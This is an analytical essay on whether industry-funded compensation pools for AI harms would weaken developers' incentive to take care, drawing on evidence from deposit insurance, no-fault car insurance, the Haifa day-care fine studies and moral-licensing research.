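The fullest proposal for a compensation pool financed by AI companies is *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020), which starts from a gap in the law. Courts generally hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and some AI systems fail in ways that nobody foresees. In one experiment, a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies had learned to look for snow, which appeared in every training picture of a wolf and in none of a husky. If a system like this injured someone, the victim might have no claim against anyone.

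Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose filling the gap with guarantee schemes like those that repay depositors when a bank fails. Membership would be compulsory, because otherwise the least reliable companies would be the most eager to join. The AI industry would pay in advance, without help from taxpayers or users, and riskier companies would pay more. Areas such as health care and finance would have separate schemes, run by the agencies that already regulate them. A victim would file a claim explaining the grounds for an award, and would give up the right to sue by accepting the award. The waiver of the right to sue comes from Tracy Pearl's proposal for a US fund for people injured by self-driving cars.

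A victim's promise not to sue does not weaken the developer's incentive to take care if the injury was unforeseeable and no court would have awarded damages. In that case, the scheme merely fails to reward safety, at least if contributions are flat. But the schemes would also cover cases in which a lawsuit would be too expensive, complex or uncertain. Giving up those claims does weaken the incentive, because a developer facing many uncertain lawsuits will lose some and settle others. In the running example, the developer's quarter share could represent a one in four chance that each victim wins. If victims with half of the claims by value took an award and gave up their lawsuits, the share would fall to an eighth, and expected harm would rise from $20 million to about $28 million. If all victims did so, the developer would have no financial reason to take care except its contribution.

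Victims with the weakest cases have the most to gain from a quick award, so those who still sue would probably have the strongest cases. This limits the damage to developers' incentives. But more generous awards would attract more of the strong cases, so it is hard to treat victims better without relieving developers of more liability.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi acknowledge moral hazard as one of the hidden costs of guarantee schemes. They mention limits on cover and cost-sharing to reduce it, but don't specify the amount of cover. They also think schemes that pay regardless of fault encourage carelessness. Their main safeguard is to charge riskier companies higher contributions, which can work only if someone can measure the risk. If the agencies fell back on flat contributions, which are simpler and cheaper to run, the scheme would have the same weakness as the pool in the example.

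### Deposit insurance

The guarantee schemes are modeled on deposit insurance, whose effect on risk researchers have studied for decades. Deposit insurance is a hard test of the idea that a pool can safely cover losses beyond a firm's means. The insurer pays depositors what a failed bank cannot, so the bank's owners still lose their investment. By the reasoning above, the insurance should make banks only slightly less careful.

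*Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016) tested this with the deposit insurance funds that eight American states passed laws to create between 1907 and 1917. Each bank paid in a very small fraction of its deposits, usually after subtracting its capital, so a bank with reckless loans paid no more than a similar bank with sound ones. State-chartered banks could join the funds, but the Supreme Court ruled that nationally chartered banks could not. The paper therefore compares insured and uninsured banks in the same states, then compares that difference with the difference between state and national banks in neighboring states, where neither type had insurance. The data cover 9,027 state banks and 1,925 national banks between 1900 and 1920.

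Insured banks lent out more of their assets, held less cash and kept their capital close to the legal minimum. They also drew deposits away from uninsured rivals. Between 1907 and 1912, deposits at state banks grew by 31% relative to national banks in the states that adopted insurance early, and by 2% in the states without it. Nebraska and South Dakota passed insurance laws in 1909 that did not take effect until years later, and their state banks began to pull ahead only once the funds were operating. This makes it less likely that a regional boom explains the result. Crop prices almost doubled during the First World War, and insured banks lent heavily to farmers. When prices fell in the early 1920s, the insured systems collapsed, and depositors lost money despite the insurance.

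Calomiris and Jaremski's explanation is that depositors stopped monitoring their banks. Before the insurance, they had moved their money away from banks that looked unsound, which kept the banks cautious. So a pool that pays only what a firm cannot pay may still make firms less careful if the people it protects would otherwise have avoided careless firms.

Other evidence is less one-sided. A 2015 study by Aldunate used a similar method on three pairs of states and found that insured banks attracted more deposits but did not take more risk or fail more often. Calomiris and Jaremski attribute the difference to its smaller sample, which included only one year before each law and one year after. The World Bank's *Deposit Insurance and the Global Financial Crisis* summarises a study of 4,109 listed banks in 96 countries. Banks were riskier where deposit insurance was generous between 2004 and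 2006, but safer there during the crisis of 2007 to 2009, when the insurance presumably stopped depositors from panicking. The harm in normal years outweighed the benefit in the crisis, and good supervision reduced the harm and increased the benefit. Some of these countries charged riskier banks higher premiums, so the study does not test flat premiums alone.

The effect may also depend on firm size. *Deposit Insurance Adoption and Bank Risk-Taking* (2013) found that banks' capital buffers and their distance from default both fell by about 15% after a country adopted deposit insurance. But large banks, banks important to the whole financial system and banks that already borrowed heavily did not respond. Perhaps depositors already expected the government to rescue the biggest banks, so formal insurance did not change their expectations. If so, a pool might change the behaviour of the largest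 AI developers less than that of smaller ones.

AI developers' customers are somewhat like bank depositors. A company choosing a model to run its accounts will avoid one that might corrupt them, but will be less careful if a pool guarantees compensation. Erdélyi and Erdélyi hope that their schemes will give people "peace of mind using AI", which is good for the victims of honest mistakes but could also make customers less watchful. Someone who catches an engineered virus, however, was never the developer's customer and could not have put pressure on it by switching to a competitor. The evidence from banks therefore applies much more to harm suffered by customers than to the catastrophes that resilience funds are mainly for.

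### No-fault car insurance

In car accidents, the victim is often a stranger. Under the traditional rules in the United States, an injured person can sue the driver who caused the accident. Between 1971 and 1976, sixteen states switched to no-fault insurance, under which each driver's own insurer pays for the driver's injuries no matter who was to blame. People in those states could sue only if their injuries were serious enough, so careless drivers had less to fear from lawsuits.

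Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, examined all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Most states that adopted no-fault laws, limiting lawsuits over accidents, also made insurance compulsory at the same time, which could itself affect how people drive. To separate the two effects, they compared no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but still allowed ordinary lawsuits, adjusting for lasting differences between states and national changes from year to year. They estimated that no-fault raised road deaths by about 6%, or 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year if it applied nationwide. Deaths rose more where the law set a higher bar for suing, as one would expect if the loss of liability was the cause. But when they looked only at the four years around each change in the law, the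 effect was smaller and not statistically significant.

Cohen and Dehejia also estimate that road deaths rose by 2% for each percentage point of drivers who became insured. This fits the theory, but it is surprisingly large. If those drivers had previously caused 1% of deaths, they would have had to become about three times as dangerous. Drivers who buy insurance only when the law forces them to may well have been more dangerous than average already, which would make the figure somewhat easier to believe. *On the Road Again* found that between 1982 and 2006, states that raised the minimum amount of insurance drivers had to buy also tended to have more deaths.

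An earlier government study, *Assessment of the Effect of No-Fault Insurance on Fatal and Injury Accident Rates* (Gallo 1984), found no significant effect. It compared the change in accidents per mile in the sixteen states that adopted no-fault insurance with the trend in the other thirty-four. The two groups differed by about 0.7% for fatal accidents and 1.5% for injury accidents, well within the range of chance. Georgia was the only state whose fatal accident rate changed unusually, and that rate fell. But the test could detect only effects larger than about 7% or 8%, so it does not contradict an increase of 6%.

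The rest of the literature is divided. Elisabeth Landes found in 1982 that no-fault increased deaths, but Zador and Lund repeated the analysis in 1986 with more years of data and found the opposite. Cohen and Dehejia describe two other studies that found no significant effect. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) found higher death rates in no-fault states between 1982 and 1994, after allowing for the possibility that states with dangerous roads were more likely to change their laws. Together, the studies make a small increase in deaths more likely than none, but an effect this small is hard to separate from the many other things that change how people drive.

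The small effect is unsurprising, because careless drivers risk their own lives whether or not they are insured. Most drivers also had liability insurance before the change, so the lawsuits that no-fault prevented would mainly have cost their insurers money. An AI developer's executives face much less physical danger from their product than drivers do from driving, and a developer that cannot buy enough insurance has more to gain from a pool than insured drivers had from no-fault. Removing liability could therefore reduce care more at an AI company than it did on American roads. However, a company whose model caused a famous disaster would lose customers and face investigations even if nobody could sue, whereas few people hear about a driver's accident.

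### Vaccines, New Zealand and the workplace

The American programme for people injured by vaccines comes closest to combining a waiver with a flat levy. Congress created it in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. An excise tax on vaccines funds the awards. The tax is 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella is taxed at $2.25 a dose, regardless of how many injuries it causes. Injured people must apply to the programme before they can sue the manufacturer, and they give up the right to sue if they accept an award.

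In theory, manufacturers should have become less careful. This is difficult to test because the law covered all makers of routine childhood vaccines at once, leaving no comparison group. Federal regulators also still decided which vaccines could be sold, and they could refuse a dangerous one regardless of the manufacturer's liability. In most places, AI developers need no such approval before a release, so liability matters more for keeping them careful. The programme was also designed to keep manufacturers producing vaccines, which made sense because vaccines prevent far more illness than they cause. Nobody can yet be as confident that every release of a powerful AI model will do more good than harm.

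New Zealand went further. Since 1974 a national scheme has paid for almost every kind of accidental injury, and in return injured people have lost the right to sue for compensation. Cohen and Dehejia cite a 1989 study in which Ian McEwin found that no-fault laws in Australia and New Zealand increased road deaths, and a 1992 study in which Rose Anne Devlin found the same for Quebec. These findings support the side of the American debate that links no-fault to more road deaths. But New Zealand's scheme began just after the 1973 oil crisis, which changed how much and how fast people drove, so the scheme's effect is hard to isolate. And as with American no-fault, the people whose liability disappeared were mostly drivers who could be hurt in the same crash.

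Workers' compensation shows that paying for injuries regardless of fault need not encourage carelessness. In the 1910s, American states made employers pay for their workers' injuries without proof of negligence. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout's 2026 article. Factories changed in many other ways over those two decades, so the insurers probably did not cause the whole decline. New Zealand's scheme also pays regardless of fault, but the important difference is that under workers' compensation an employer or its insurer still had to pay when the employer's own workers got hurt. An AI guarantee scheme could likewise spare victims a lawsuit and then bill the responsible developer for the award.

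## When a fine is treated as a fee: the day-care studies

The developer in the running example has so far cared only about money. Real developers employ people who would be ashamed to cause a disaster, which gives them another reason to be careful. A payment could weaken that reason even if it did not change the developer's liability. The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from studies of parents who were late to collect their children from day care.

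### Prices and sanctions

A parking meter and a parking fine both take a driver's money, but a driver who feeds the meter has done nothing wrong. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter calls money paid for doing what is allowed a price, and a penalty for doing what is forbidden a sanction. *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), the magazine *Regulation*'s summary of the article, explains that a price usually rises gradually, so another quarter of an hour at the meter costs a little more. With a sanction, the cost jumps at the line between allowed and forbidden, so a driver who stops in an ambulance bay for one minute owes the whole fine.

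Most people stay clear of such a line, so moving it changes their behaviour more than a moderate change in the penalty does. People who face a price weigh it against what they gain, and even a small increase will deter some of them.

Prices and sanctions also differ in who makes the decision. Cooter (1999) writes in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* that someone who only has to pay for a harm is free to choose whether to cause it, whereas punishment puts the community's judgement above the individual's. He thinks prohibitions are sometimes better for harms that money cannot compensate for, such as the death of a child.

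Officials need to measure the harm to set a price well, whereas to set a sanction well they need to know what good conduct is. A regulator may be confident that a developer should check whether a model helps people make biological weapons, yet have no idea how much harm skipping the check would do. By Cooter's reasoning, the regulator should then set a rule with a penalty. But the rule fails if people treat the penalty as a price, as when a driver blocks an ambulance bay because the errand is worth more to him than the fine.

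### Ten day-care centres in Haifa

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested whether a fine would make parents more punctual. They followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks between January and June 1998. Most of the centres had about 35 children, aged one to four, and all closed at 4 p.m. The contract with parents specified no consequence for coming late. When a parent was late, a teacher had to wait with the child.

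For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing. At the start of week 17, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

The fine was ten shekels, about $2.70, for any delay of more than ten minutes, however long. A parking fine in Israel was 75 shekels. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so a parent who came half an hour late paid roughly what a babysitter would have charged. The centres added the fines to the monthly bill, and the money went to the owner, not to the teacher who had stayed late.

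The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre each week, calculated from the published counts.

| Weeks | Stage | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8 | First four weeks of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16 | Rest of the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20 | After the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals roughly doubled at the centres with the fine and stayed high after it ended. The number rose by at least 70% at each of these six centres while the fine was in force, and changed little on average at the four centres without a fine. The initial difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance. In the first week of the fine, late arrivals fell slightly, from 7.8 to 6.5 per centre, before climbing to 17.2 in the fourth week.

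Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have kept parents on time. They mention American day-care centres that charge much more for late pickups and seem to have few of them.

### What the fine may have told parents

One of their explanations, which does not involve guilt, is that parents could infer from the small fine that nothing worse was likely to happen if they were late too often. Before the fine, they did not know what would happen. The manager might do nothing or might expel the child.

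In the researchers' model, a strict manager can expel a child, while a mild one can only impose a fine. Parents cannot tell which type they face, so they limit their lateness. When the manager introduces a fine, they learn that the manager is mild. Because they value the extra time more than the fine, they come as late as they like. Withdrawing the fine does not make the manager seem stricter, so they keep coming late.

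Suppose being late is worth 15 shekels to a parent, who values the child's place at 2,000 shekels and sees a 1 in 100 chance of losing it by being late again. The expected loss from being late is 20 shekels, so the parent comes on time. If the parent concludes from a 10-shekel fine that nobody will expel the child, being late costs only the 10 shekels, and the parent comes late. Once the fine ends, being late costs nothing, so the parent keeps doing it.

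The other main explanation is crowding out, in which a money incentive weakens a moral or social motive. Parents may have seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they should not exploit, and then, once it cost 10 shekels, as a service they could buy as often as they liked without guilt. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another rule, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", to explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended. They admit that this account needs three social norms to explain three facts.

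They support it with a separate experiment in which people answered 50 questions from an IQ test for a fixed payment of 60 shekels. Those also offered a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those offered nothing extra. The tiny payment seems to have made people see the test as a poorly paid job rather than an obligation to the researchers.

Lateness may also have encouraged more lateness. The first late parent keeps a teacher from going home, but if others are already late, one more makes almost no difference. Parents who noticed this may have felt less need to hurry, regardless of why the others were late.

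Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data cannot rule out either of the main explanations. The slow rise in lateness fits the first well, because parents would have needed time to find out that nothing worse than the fine would happen, but guilt could also have faded gradually. A believable threat of expulsion would deal with the first problem, while the second would require persuading parents that lateness was still wrong.

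Lasting harm to cooperation does not prove that people's consciences have changed either. *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* reports eight laboratory experiments in which an employer offered a wage and a worker chose how hard to work. Incentives reduced voluntary effort even after the researchers removed them. This was mainly because employers offered lower wages, rather than because workers had become less willing to repay a generous one.

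### A second study in Israel

In a passage quoted by Econlib, the economist Ariel Rubinstein complained that behavioural economists accept appealing results without enough criticism, and he used the Haifa study as an example. In their follow-up, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini adopted some of his suggestions. Most notably, the managers agreed to let Rubinstein telephone them to ask about the study.

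The design was otherwise much the same, with ten centres, 18 weeks and a 10-shekel fine at six of them. Late arrivals again rose at those six centres but not at the other four. After the fine ended in week 16, late arrivals rose further, and this time the increase was statistically significant. The researchers also recorded each family's delays, and found that lateness increased most among the families who had been late most often before the fine. If developers behaved similarly, a levy would increase risk-taking most among those that were already the least careful.

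The second study makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke. But the same researchers ran both studies with the same small fine, so the second provides little evidence about whether a different fine would work better.

### A French town where the fine worked

Asnières-sur-Seine, a town of about 83,000 people near Paris, began fining late parents at its 32 children's leisure centres in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, estimate that late pick-ups fell from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of about 40%.

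| | Haifa | Asnières-sur-Seine |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the fine | 10 shekels per child (about $2.70) | €1 to €10 for each quarter of an hour, depending on family income |
| Longer delays | Cost no more | Cost more |
| Preparation | A notice on the board | A year of meetings that included parents, then a letter to every family |
| Reason given | Some parents had been coming late | Lateness disrupted the lives of staff |
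| Worst stated consequence | The fine | Exclusion of the child |
| Late arrivals | Roughly doubled | Fell by about 40% |

The French evidence is weaker than the evidence from Haifa because every centre in the town introduced the fine, leaving none for comparison. Only 11 centres had kept usable records for 2012, so Deschamps and Pénin assumed that the other 21 had been similar. At those 11 centres, late pick-ups fell from 271 in the first five months of 2012 to 157 in the same months of 2013. The number fell at seven centres, stayed the same at one and rose at three. Staff probably recorded lateness less thoroughly before it led to a bill, in which case the true drop was larger.

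Parents in Asnières were also late less often before the fine, for about 0.6% of pick-ups compared with nearly 5% in Haifa. Parents who already took punctuality seriously may have been more willing to see the fine as a reminder of their duty.

### Which features mattered

Deschamps and Pénin say they cannot separate the effects of the French scheme's features, because the town introduced them all together. The fine was harder to ignore than the one in Haifa. An hour's delay cost the richest families €40. It cost a family with two children and both parents working full time on the minimum wage €12, more than either parent earned in an hour.

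Charging by the quarter-hour may have discouraged longer delays. At the 11 centres with records, the share of delays over 15 minutes fell from 51% to 40%. But the average delay fell by only about a minute, so most of the improvement came from parents being late less often.

The threat of exclusion addresses the first explanation of the Haifa result. When Deschamps and Pénin wrote, the town had not excluded anyone or specified how many late pick-ups would lead to exclusion, so parents could not conclude that the fine was the worst that could happen.

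The town addressed guilt when it explained the new fines. Its letter mentioned the cost to the town but focused more on the staff, who had their own families to get home to. The mayor told the council that staff had seen one parent in the supermarket before the parent collected a child an hour late without apologising. The town received only two complaints about the fines, which suggests that most parents accepted them as fair.

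A later replication casts more doubt on the idea that fines generally crowd out conscience. The researchers described the day-care situation to people in an online survey and ran a similar survey about reporting income for tax. They randomly assigned people to one of two fines or to a measure that appealed to social norms. In both surveys, the fines made people less inclined to break the rules. The researchers found very little sign that fines weakened social motives, and people's answers returned to their starting point once the fine ended. However, the situations were imaginary, and someone who expects a small fine to get them to the day-care centre on time may feel differently when a meeting overruns.

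Averages can also hide opposite reactions. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Depending on their group, people who failed owed the partner nothing, a small sum, or a sum proportional to the extra work. On average, the three groups did the task equally well, because having to pay the partner for failing made considerate people less reliable and selfish people more reliable.

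In another version, the payment went to the experimenter instead of the partner, and considerate people became more reliable. They could no longer see the payment as compensating the partner, so it felt more like a penalty. This is a problem for resilience funds, which spend developers' money on protecting the people AI might harm, because a developer could see its payment as compensating those people in advance. Sending the money to the general budget might avoid this, but the fund would then have nothing to spend.

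*Economic incentives and social preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2011), a survey of 50 experiments, found that incentives often crowded out people's social motives but could also strengthen them. The Haifa result could therefore occur elsewhere, but it is not a general rule about fines.

### Conscience in the running example

Suppose that conscience and concern for its reputation make the developer act as if it bore another 0.11 of the harm, on top of the quarter it expects to pay for. A $1 billion disaster would then count as a loss of $360 million in its decisions. In millions of dollars, the developer chooses care, e, to minimise

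36/(1 + e) + e.

The minimum is at 1 + e = 6, so the developer spends $5 million on care, and expected harm is about $16.7 million. If paying a levy removed the extra motive, care would fall back to $4 million and expected harm would rise to $20 million. The licensing effect would be about $3.3 million in added expected harm per release, even though the levy had not reduced the developer's liability.

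Conscience matters much more when there is no liability. Motivated only by the extra 0.11, the developer would spend about $2.3 million on care, leaving expected harm of about $30 million. If the levy removed that motive too, the developer would spend nothing and expected harm would be $100 million.

A levy could also strengthen the motive, as the French fine may have done. If agreeing on the levy persuaded managers to take the danger more seriously, raising the extra motive from 0.11 to 0.24, the developer would spend $6 million on care. Expected harm would fall to about $14.3 million, so the licensing effect would be negative.

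### A levy that is due whatever the firm does

Parents owed the day-care fine each time they were late, whereas a developer owes a flat levy however careful it is, so the levy is harder to see as the price of carelessness. A closer equivalent would be a small charge on every parent's monthly bill to pay teachers for staying late. Punctual parents might see the charge as just another cost of day care, or they might feel that they may as well use the extra time they have already paid for. We cannot tell from the day-care studies which is more likely.

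An online experiment has tested a smaller difference, the timing of the payment. Teixeira (2024), in *Fines vs. Fees*, gave 201 people the chance to take money from another participant. Taking any amount cost 100 points, worth 50 pence. One group had to pay before taking anything, and the other paid afterwards. Paying first reduced the total amount taken, but paying afterwards had no significant effect.

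The improvement came from people who decided not to pay and so took nothing, which makes it less reassuring about payments made in advance than it seems. Under a compulsory levy, developers could avoid paying only by leaving the business. In both groups, people who did take money took more than they would have without the charge, even after Teixeira allowed for what the charge had cost them. They also thought taking a large amount was more acceptable when there was a charge. A developer that has to pay may be more like these people than like those who chose not to pay.

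If a flat levy did weaken conscience, it would give developers no new reason to take care in its place. By contrast, the Haifa fine made lateness more expensive, and the payments in Kornhauser and colleagues' experiment made selfish people more reliable. It is a separate question whether companies have anything like a parent's guilt to lose.

The first explanation of the Haifa result, that the fine showed parents how mild the consequences would be, applies more easily to a flat levy because it doesn't require the payment to depend on conduct or the payer to have a conscience. If Congress passed one of the proposed levies but none of the proposed powers to block releases, developers might conclude that it was unwilling to pass anything stricter, and those that had been careful partly to avoid stricter rules would have less reason to stay careful. New York's charge is less likely to give that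 impression because the same law imposes safety duties.

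## Whether firms respond as the parents did

A parent who arrives late may feel guilty about making the teacher wait, but a company has no such feelings, and it employs accountants and lawyers to work out what an accident would cost. If AI developers already treat safety as one cost among others, a levy would crowd out little moral motivation. In the running example, the extra motive would be zero from the start instead of 0.11 of the harm, so a levy could not remove it.

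The opposing view is that people in and around a company restrain its risk-taking, and that a levy could weaken this restraint. Engineers can refuse to work on a release or resign in public, founders may have promised to put safety first, and customers and politicians can turn against a company they distrust. Paying the levy could make colleagues, journalists and politicians more lenient. Even a company that cared only about profit could then take more risk, because it would have less reason to fear that a bad reputation would reduce its sales.

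### Blocked hospital beds in Norway

Norwegian municipalities run the nursing homes and home care that many elderly patients need after a hospital stay. If a municipality has no place ready, the patient stays in a hospital bed that someone else could use, a problem hospitals call bed-blocking. For some years, only some hospitals fined municipalities for this.

In *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?*, Holmås, Kjerstad and colleagues (2008) studied a change in the areas served by two large hospitals. The change moved some care providers from a hospital that used fines to one that did not, and moved others the opposite way. Bed-blocking fell among providers that were no longer subject to fines and rose among those that became subject to them. The researchers concluded that the fines had crowded out the providers' own motivation to find places for patients.

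A national trend is unlikely to explain the result, because providers moved in both directions, but a difference between the two hospitals could. Kverndokk and Melberg (2016), in *Using Fees to Reduce Bed-Blocking*, describe closer cooperation as the alternative to fines. A hospital that calls the municipality a week before a patient is ready will probably free the bed sooner, whether or not it also sends a bill.

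The early fines were also weak. They started only ten days after the patient was ready to leave, and hospitals often did not charge them. In January 2012 Norway made the fine compulsory from the first day and set it at 4,000 kroner a day, roughly €500. Bed-blocking fell by 58% in a year, from 128,157 days in 2011 to 53,581 in 2012. Far fewer patients waited four days or more, although the number who waited a single day rose.

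Those raw totals don't adjust for hospitals' behaviour, which also changed. Hospitals reported 94% more patients as ready to leave, perhaps because each extra day now earned them money. Kverndokk and Melberg argue that the fee's true effect was larger than the totals suggest, because hospitals were counting more patients and counting them earlier.

The government also moved 560 million kroner from the hospitals' budgets to the municipalities' to help them look after the patients. At the new rate, the blocked days of 2011 would have cost the municipalities about 513 million, so as a group they were no poorer, but each extra day still cost them 4,000 kroner. Some of the improvement may have come from the new money, which could pay for nursing-home places. If the fee caused most of it, it did so by making each delay expensive, which a flat levy would not do.

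Weaker versions of the fee have achieved less. Denmark's was about half as large and had a limited effect. England introduced one in 2003, but most hospitals chose not to charge it. *Coordination between primary and secondary care* found that even under Norway's compulsory scheme, one hospital billed for only 60% of the extra days, because of poor records and legal disputes. Organisations seem to respond to a substantial charge much as economists would expect, but Holmås and colleagues' result leaves open the possibility that a small charge that hospitals seldom enforce does more harm than good.

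### Fines on American paper mills

When American regulators fined a paper mill for polluting a river, most of the improvement came from mills that had not been fined. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large pulp and paper mills under 23 regulators, using data from 1988 to 1996. The mills reported their releases of solid matter and oxygen-depleting waste each month, and in an average month a little over 2% exceeded their limits.

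After a regulator fined one mill, the probability of a violation fell by about 64% across the state in the following year and by about 27% in the year after that. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Regulators each oversaw about nine of these mills on average, so studying only the fined mill would have missed most of the effect. Formal warnings and orders without fines had no detectable effect.

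Shimshack and Ward's explanation is that mills do not know how strict their regulator is and learn from what happens to their neighbours. Few violations led to any penalty, so a mill had good reason to expect leniency until it saw a neighbour fined. The Haifa parents may have reasoned the same way but reached the opposite conclusion, because their small fine suggested that the manager would do nothing worse.

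Because the mills measured their own pollution, the estimates are too high if fines led them to hide violations. Shimshack and Ward checked whether, in the year after a fine, mills complied less often when an inspector was present, and found no significant difference. They also assume, rather than test, that mills break the rules when it pays, but a manager might instead have cleaned up out of embarrassment at seeing a neighbour in the newspaper.

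The leading AI developers are few and closely watch what happens to each other, so a fine on one might also influence the rest by showing them that a regulator has noticed bad conduct and acted on it. A levy on all of them would not have this effect, because a developer that receives the same bill as its rivals learns nothing about what would happen if it broke a rule.

### Households that paid to offset their electricity

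Carbon offsets resemble resilience payments more closely than fines do, because the buyer has done nothing forbidden and the money pays for protection elsewhere. Harding and Rapson (2018), in *Does Absolution Promote Sin?*, studied customers of the Californian utility PG&E who could pay a small extra charge to offset all the emissions from their electricity. The utility spent the money on projects such as planting trees and capturing methane. After signing up, households used 1% to 3% more electricity.

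Harding and Rapson show that such a response can be perfectly rational. Write x for the amount of electricity a household uses, u′(x) for the benefit of one more unit, and p for the price. A household that worries about the climate also feels a cost, g, for each unit. Before joining the programme, it uses electricity until

u′(x) = p + g.

The offset removes the worry but adds a charge, π, to each unit. The household now continues until

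u′(x) = p + π.

A household that joins uses more electricity if the offset's price, π, is less than the monetary equivalent of its worry, g. Suppose a unit of electricity costs 20 cents, worry adds the equivalent of 2 cents, and the offset costs half a cent. Joining lowers the household's perceived cost from 22 cents to 20.5. The model also predicts that the most worried households will increase their use most, because they had been holding back the most.

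A flat levy adds nothing to the cost of taking more risk, so π is zero. If paying it eased the worry of the developer's managers even slightly, they would take more risk. But they may feel no relief, because the levy, unlike a genuine offset, does not cancel the harm from what they do next. Genuine offsets covered a household's additional emissions because the programme bought more of them whenever the household used more electricity.

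The increase in electricity use was small compared with what the households had paid to offset. Even after a 3% increase, the programme would reduce emissions if the offsets delivered more than about 3% of the promised reductions. Joining also may not have caused the increase. A household that was expecting a baby or about to buy an electric car might have joined because it knew its use would rise, and Harding and Rapson say they cannot fully rule this out.

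Jacobsen, Kotchen and Vandenbergh found a similar pattern in a 2012 study of a green-electricity programme in Memphis, Tennessee. Households that bought the minimum amount of green power increased their electricity use by about 2.5%, while those that bought more did not change their use. Perhaps the smallest purchase was enough to ease the consciences of people who did not care much, while people who cared more made the larger purchases. If companies are similar, a cheap gift, such as credits for a developer's own models, is a greater concern than an expensive one.

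### Workers whose employer gave to charity

List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, tested experimentally whether a company's good deeds affect its staff. They employed more than 1,500 people and introduced a socially responsible programme for some of them. The number who shirked their main duties was 24% higher with the programme. Their 2017 working paper had reported 20% more shirking among more than 3,000 workers.

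List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. Here, the workers seem to have felt freer to behave badly because their employer had done something good. The equivalent in an AI company would be a tester who skips a tedious check because the company already does a lot for biosecurity.

However, the workers were not much like an AI company's staff. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, List and Momeni hired them as gig workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. Such workers have little to lose if they disappoint an employer they will never meet. A safety researcher who joined a company to prevent disasters has a career and colleagues to think about, and would probably not stop caring about safety because the company made a donation. The donation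 might more easily influence managers who never shared the researcher's concerns.

### How well moral licensing has held up

Psychologists have tested moral licensing mainly on individuals. In Monin and Miller's 2001 experiment, which started this research, people who had chosen a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a White applicant for another. Later experiments asked people to recall a good deed or imagine giving to charity and then gave them a chance to cheat or be selfish.

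An early meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many such experiments, put the average effect at 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who had done a good deed then behaved worse than about 62% of the people who had not. But journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, so an average of published results tends to be too high. Kuper and Bott, in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this in two ways. One method reduced the effect to 0.18 and the other to practically zero (−0.05).

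Replications have been even more discouraging. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated a random sample of published experiments that could be run online, with two and a half times as many participants. The table compares the original results with the 25 findings from the replications. Moral consistency means that people who had done something good went on to behave better.

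| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Moral consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

Most of the original experiments were too small. The median study had a 59% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it reported, and only an 11% chance of detecting one as small as the replication found. The five replications in which people behaved consistently all concerned environmental behaviour or charitable giving, which are closer to resilience gifts than most of the other topics. If developers behaved like those participants, paying would make them more careful. The clearer of the two licensing results concerned people who were dishonest about their income, which is less comforting because regulators depend on companies to report honestly.

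Two other large replications failed to support licensing. *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, records that a test with 940 people did not reproduce a well-known licensing result. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated one of Monin and Miller's experiments with 932 people and found no consistent effect.

All of these people took part online, which may matter. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compared those in which someone could see what participants did with those in which nobody could. After correcting for publication bias, they found a licensing effect of 0.51 when someone was watching and −0.01 when nobody was. In the observed experiments, the data were about nine times as likely if licensing existed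 as if it did not, while in the unobserved experiments they were about nine times as likely if it did not exist as if it did.

Their explanation is that people license themselves in front of others. Someone who has just earned a good reputation can behave a little worse without losing it. People alone at a computer have no audience, which would explain why the online replications found so little licensing. But the researchers did not choose which experiments had an audience, and those that did may have differed in other ways. They also left out experiments like List and Momeni's, in which people might feel licensed by somebody else's good deed.

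If Rotella and colleagues are right that licensing depends more on reputation than on conscience, it could apply to AI companies, whose gifts and releases both attract publicity. The risk would be greatest for voluntary gifts, since a company gets little credit for paying a tax that the law imposes on all its rivals. It would also be greatest where the public can see the gift but cannot easily judge the company's precautions. For example, outsiders can count the respirators a developer paid for but may never learn that it cut a test from six weeks to two.

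The evidence on individuals makes a large, general licensing effect unlikely. It doesn't rule out an effect on companies, which have public relations departments that use good deeds to build goodwill.

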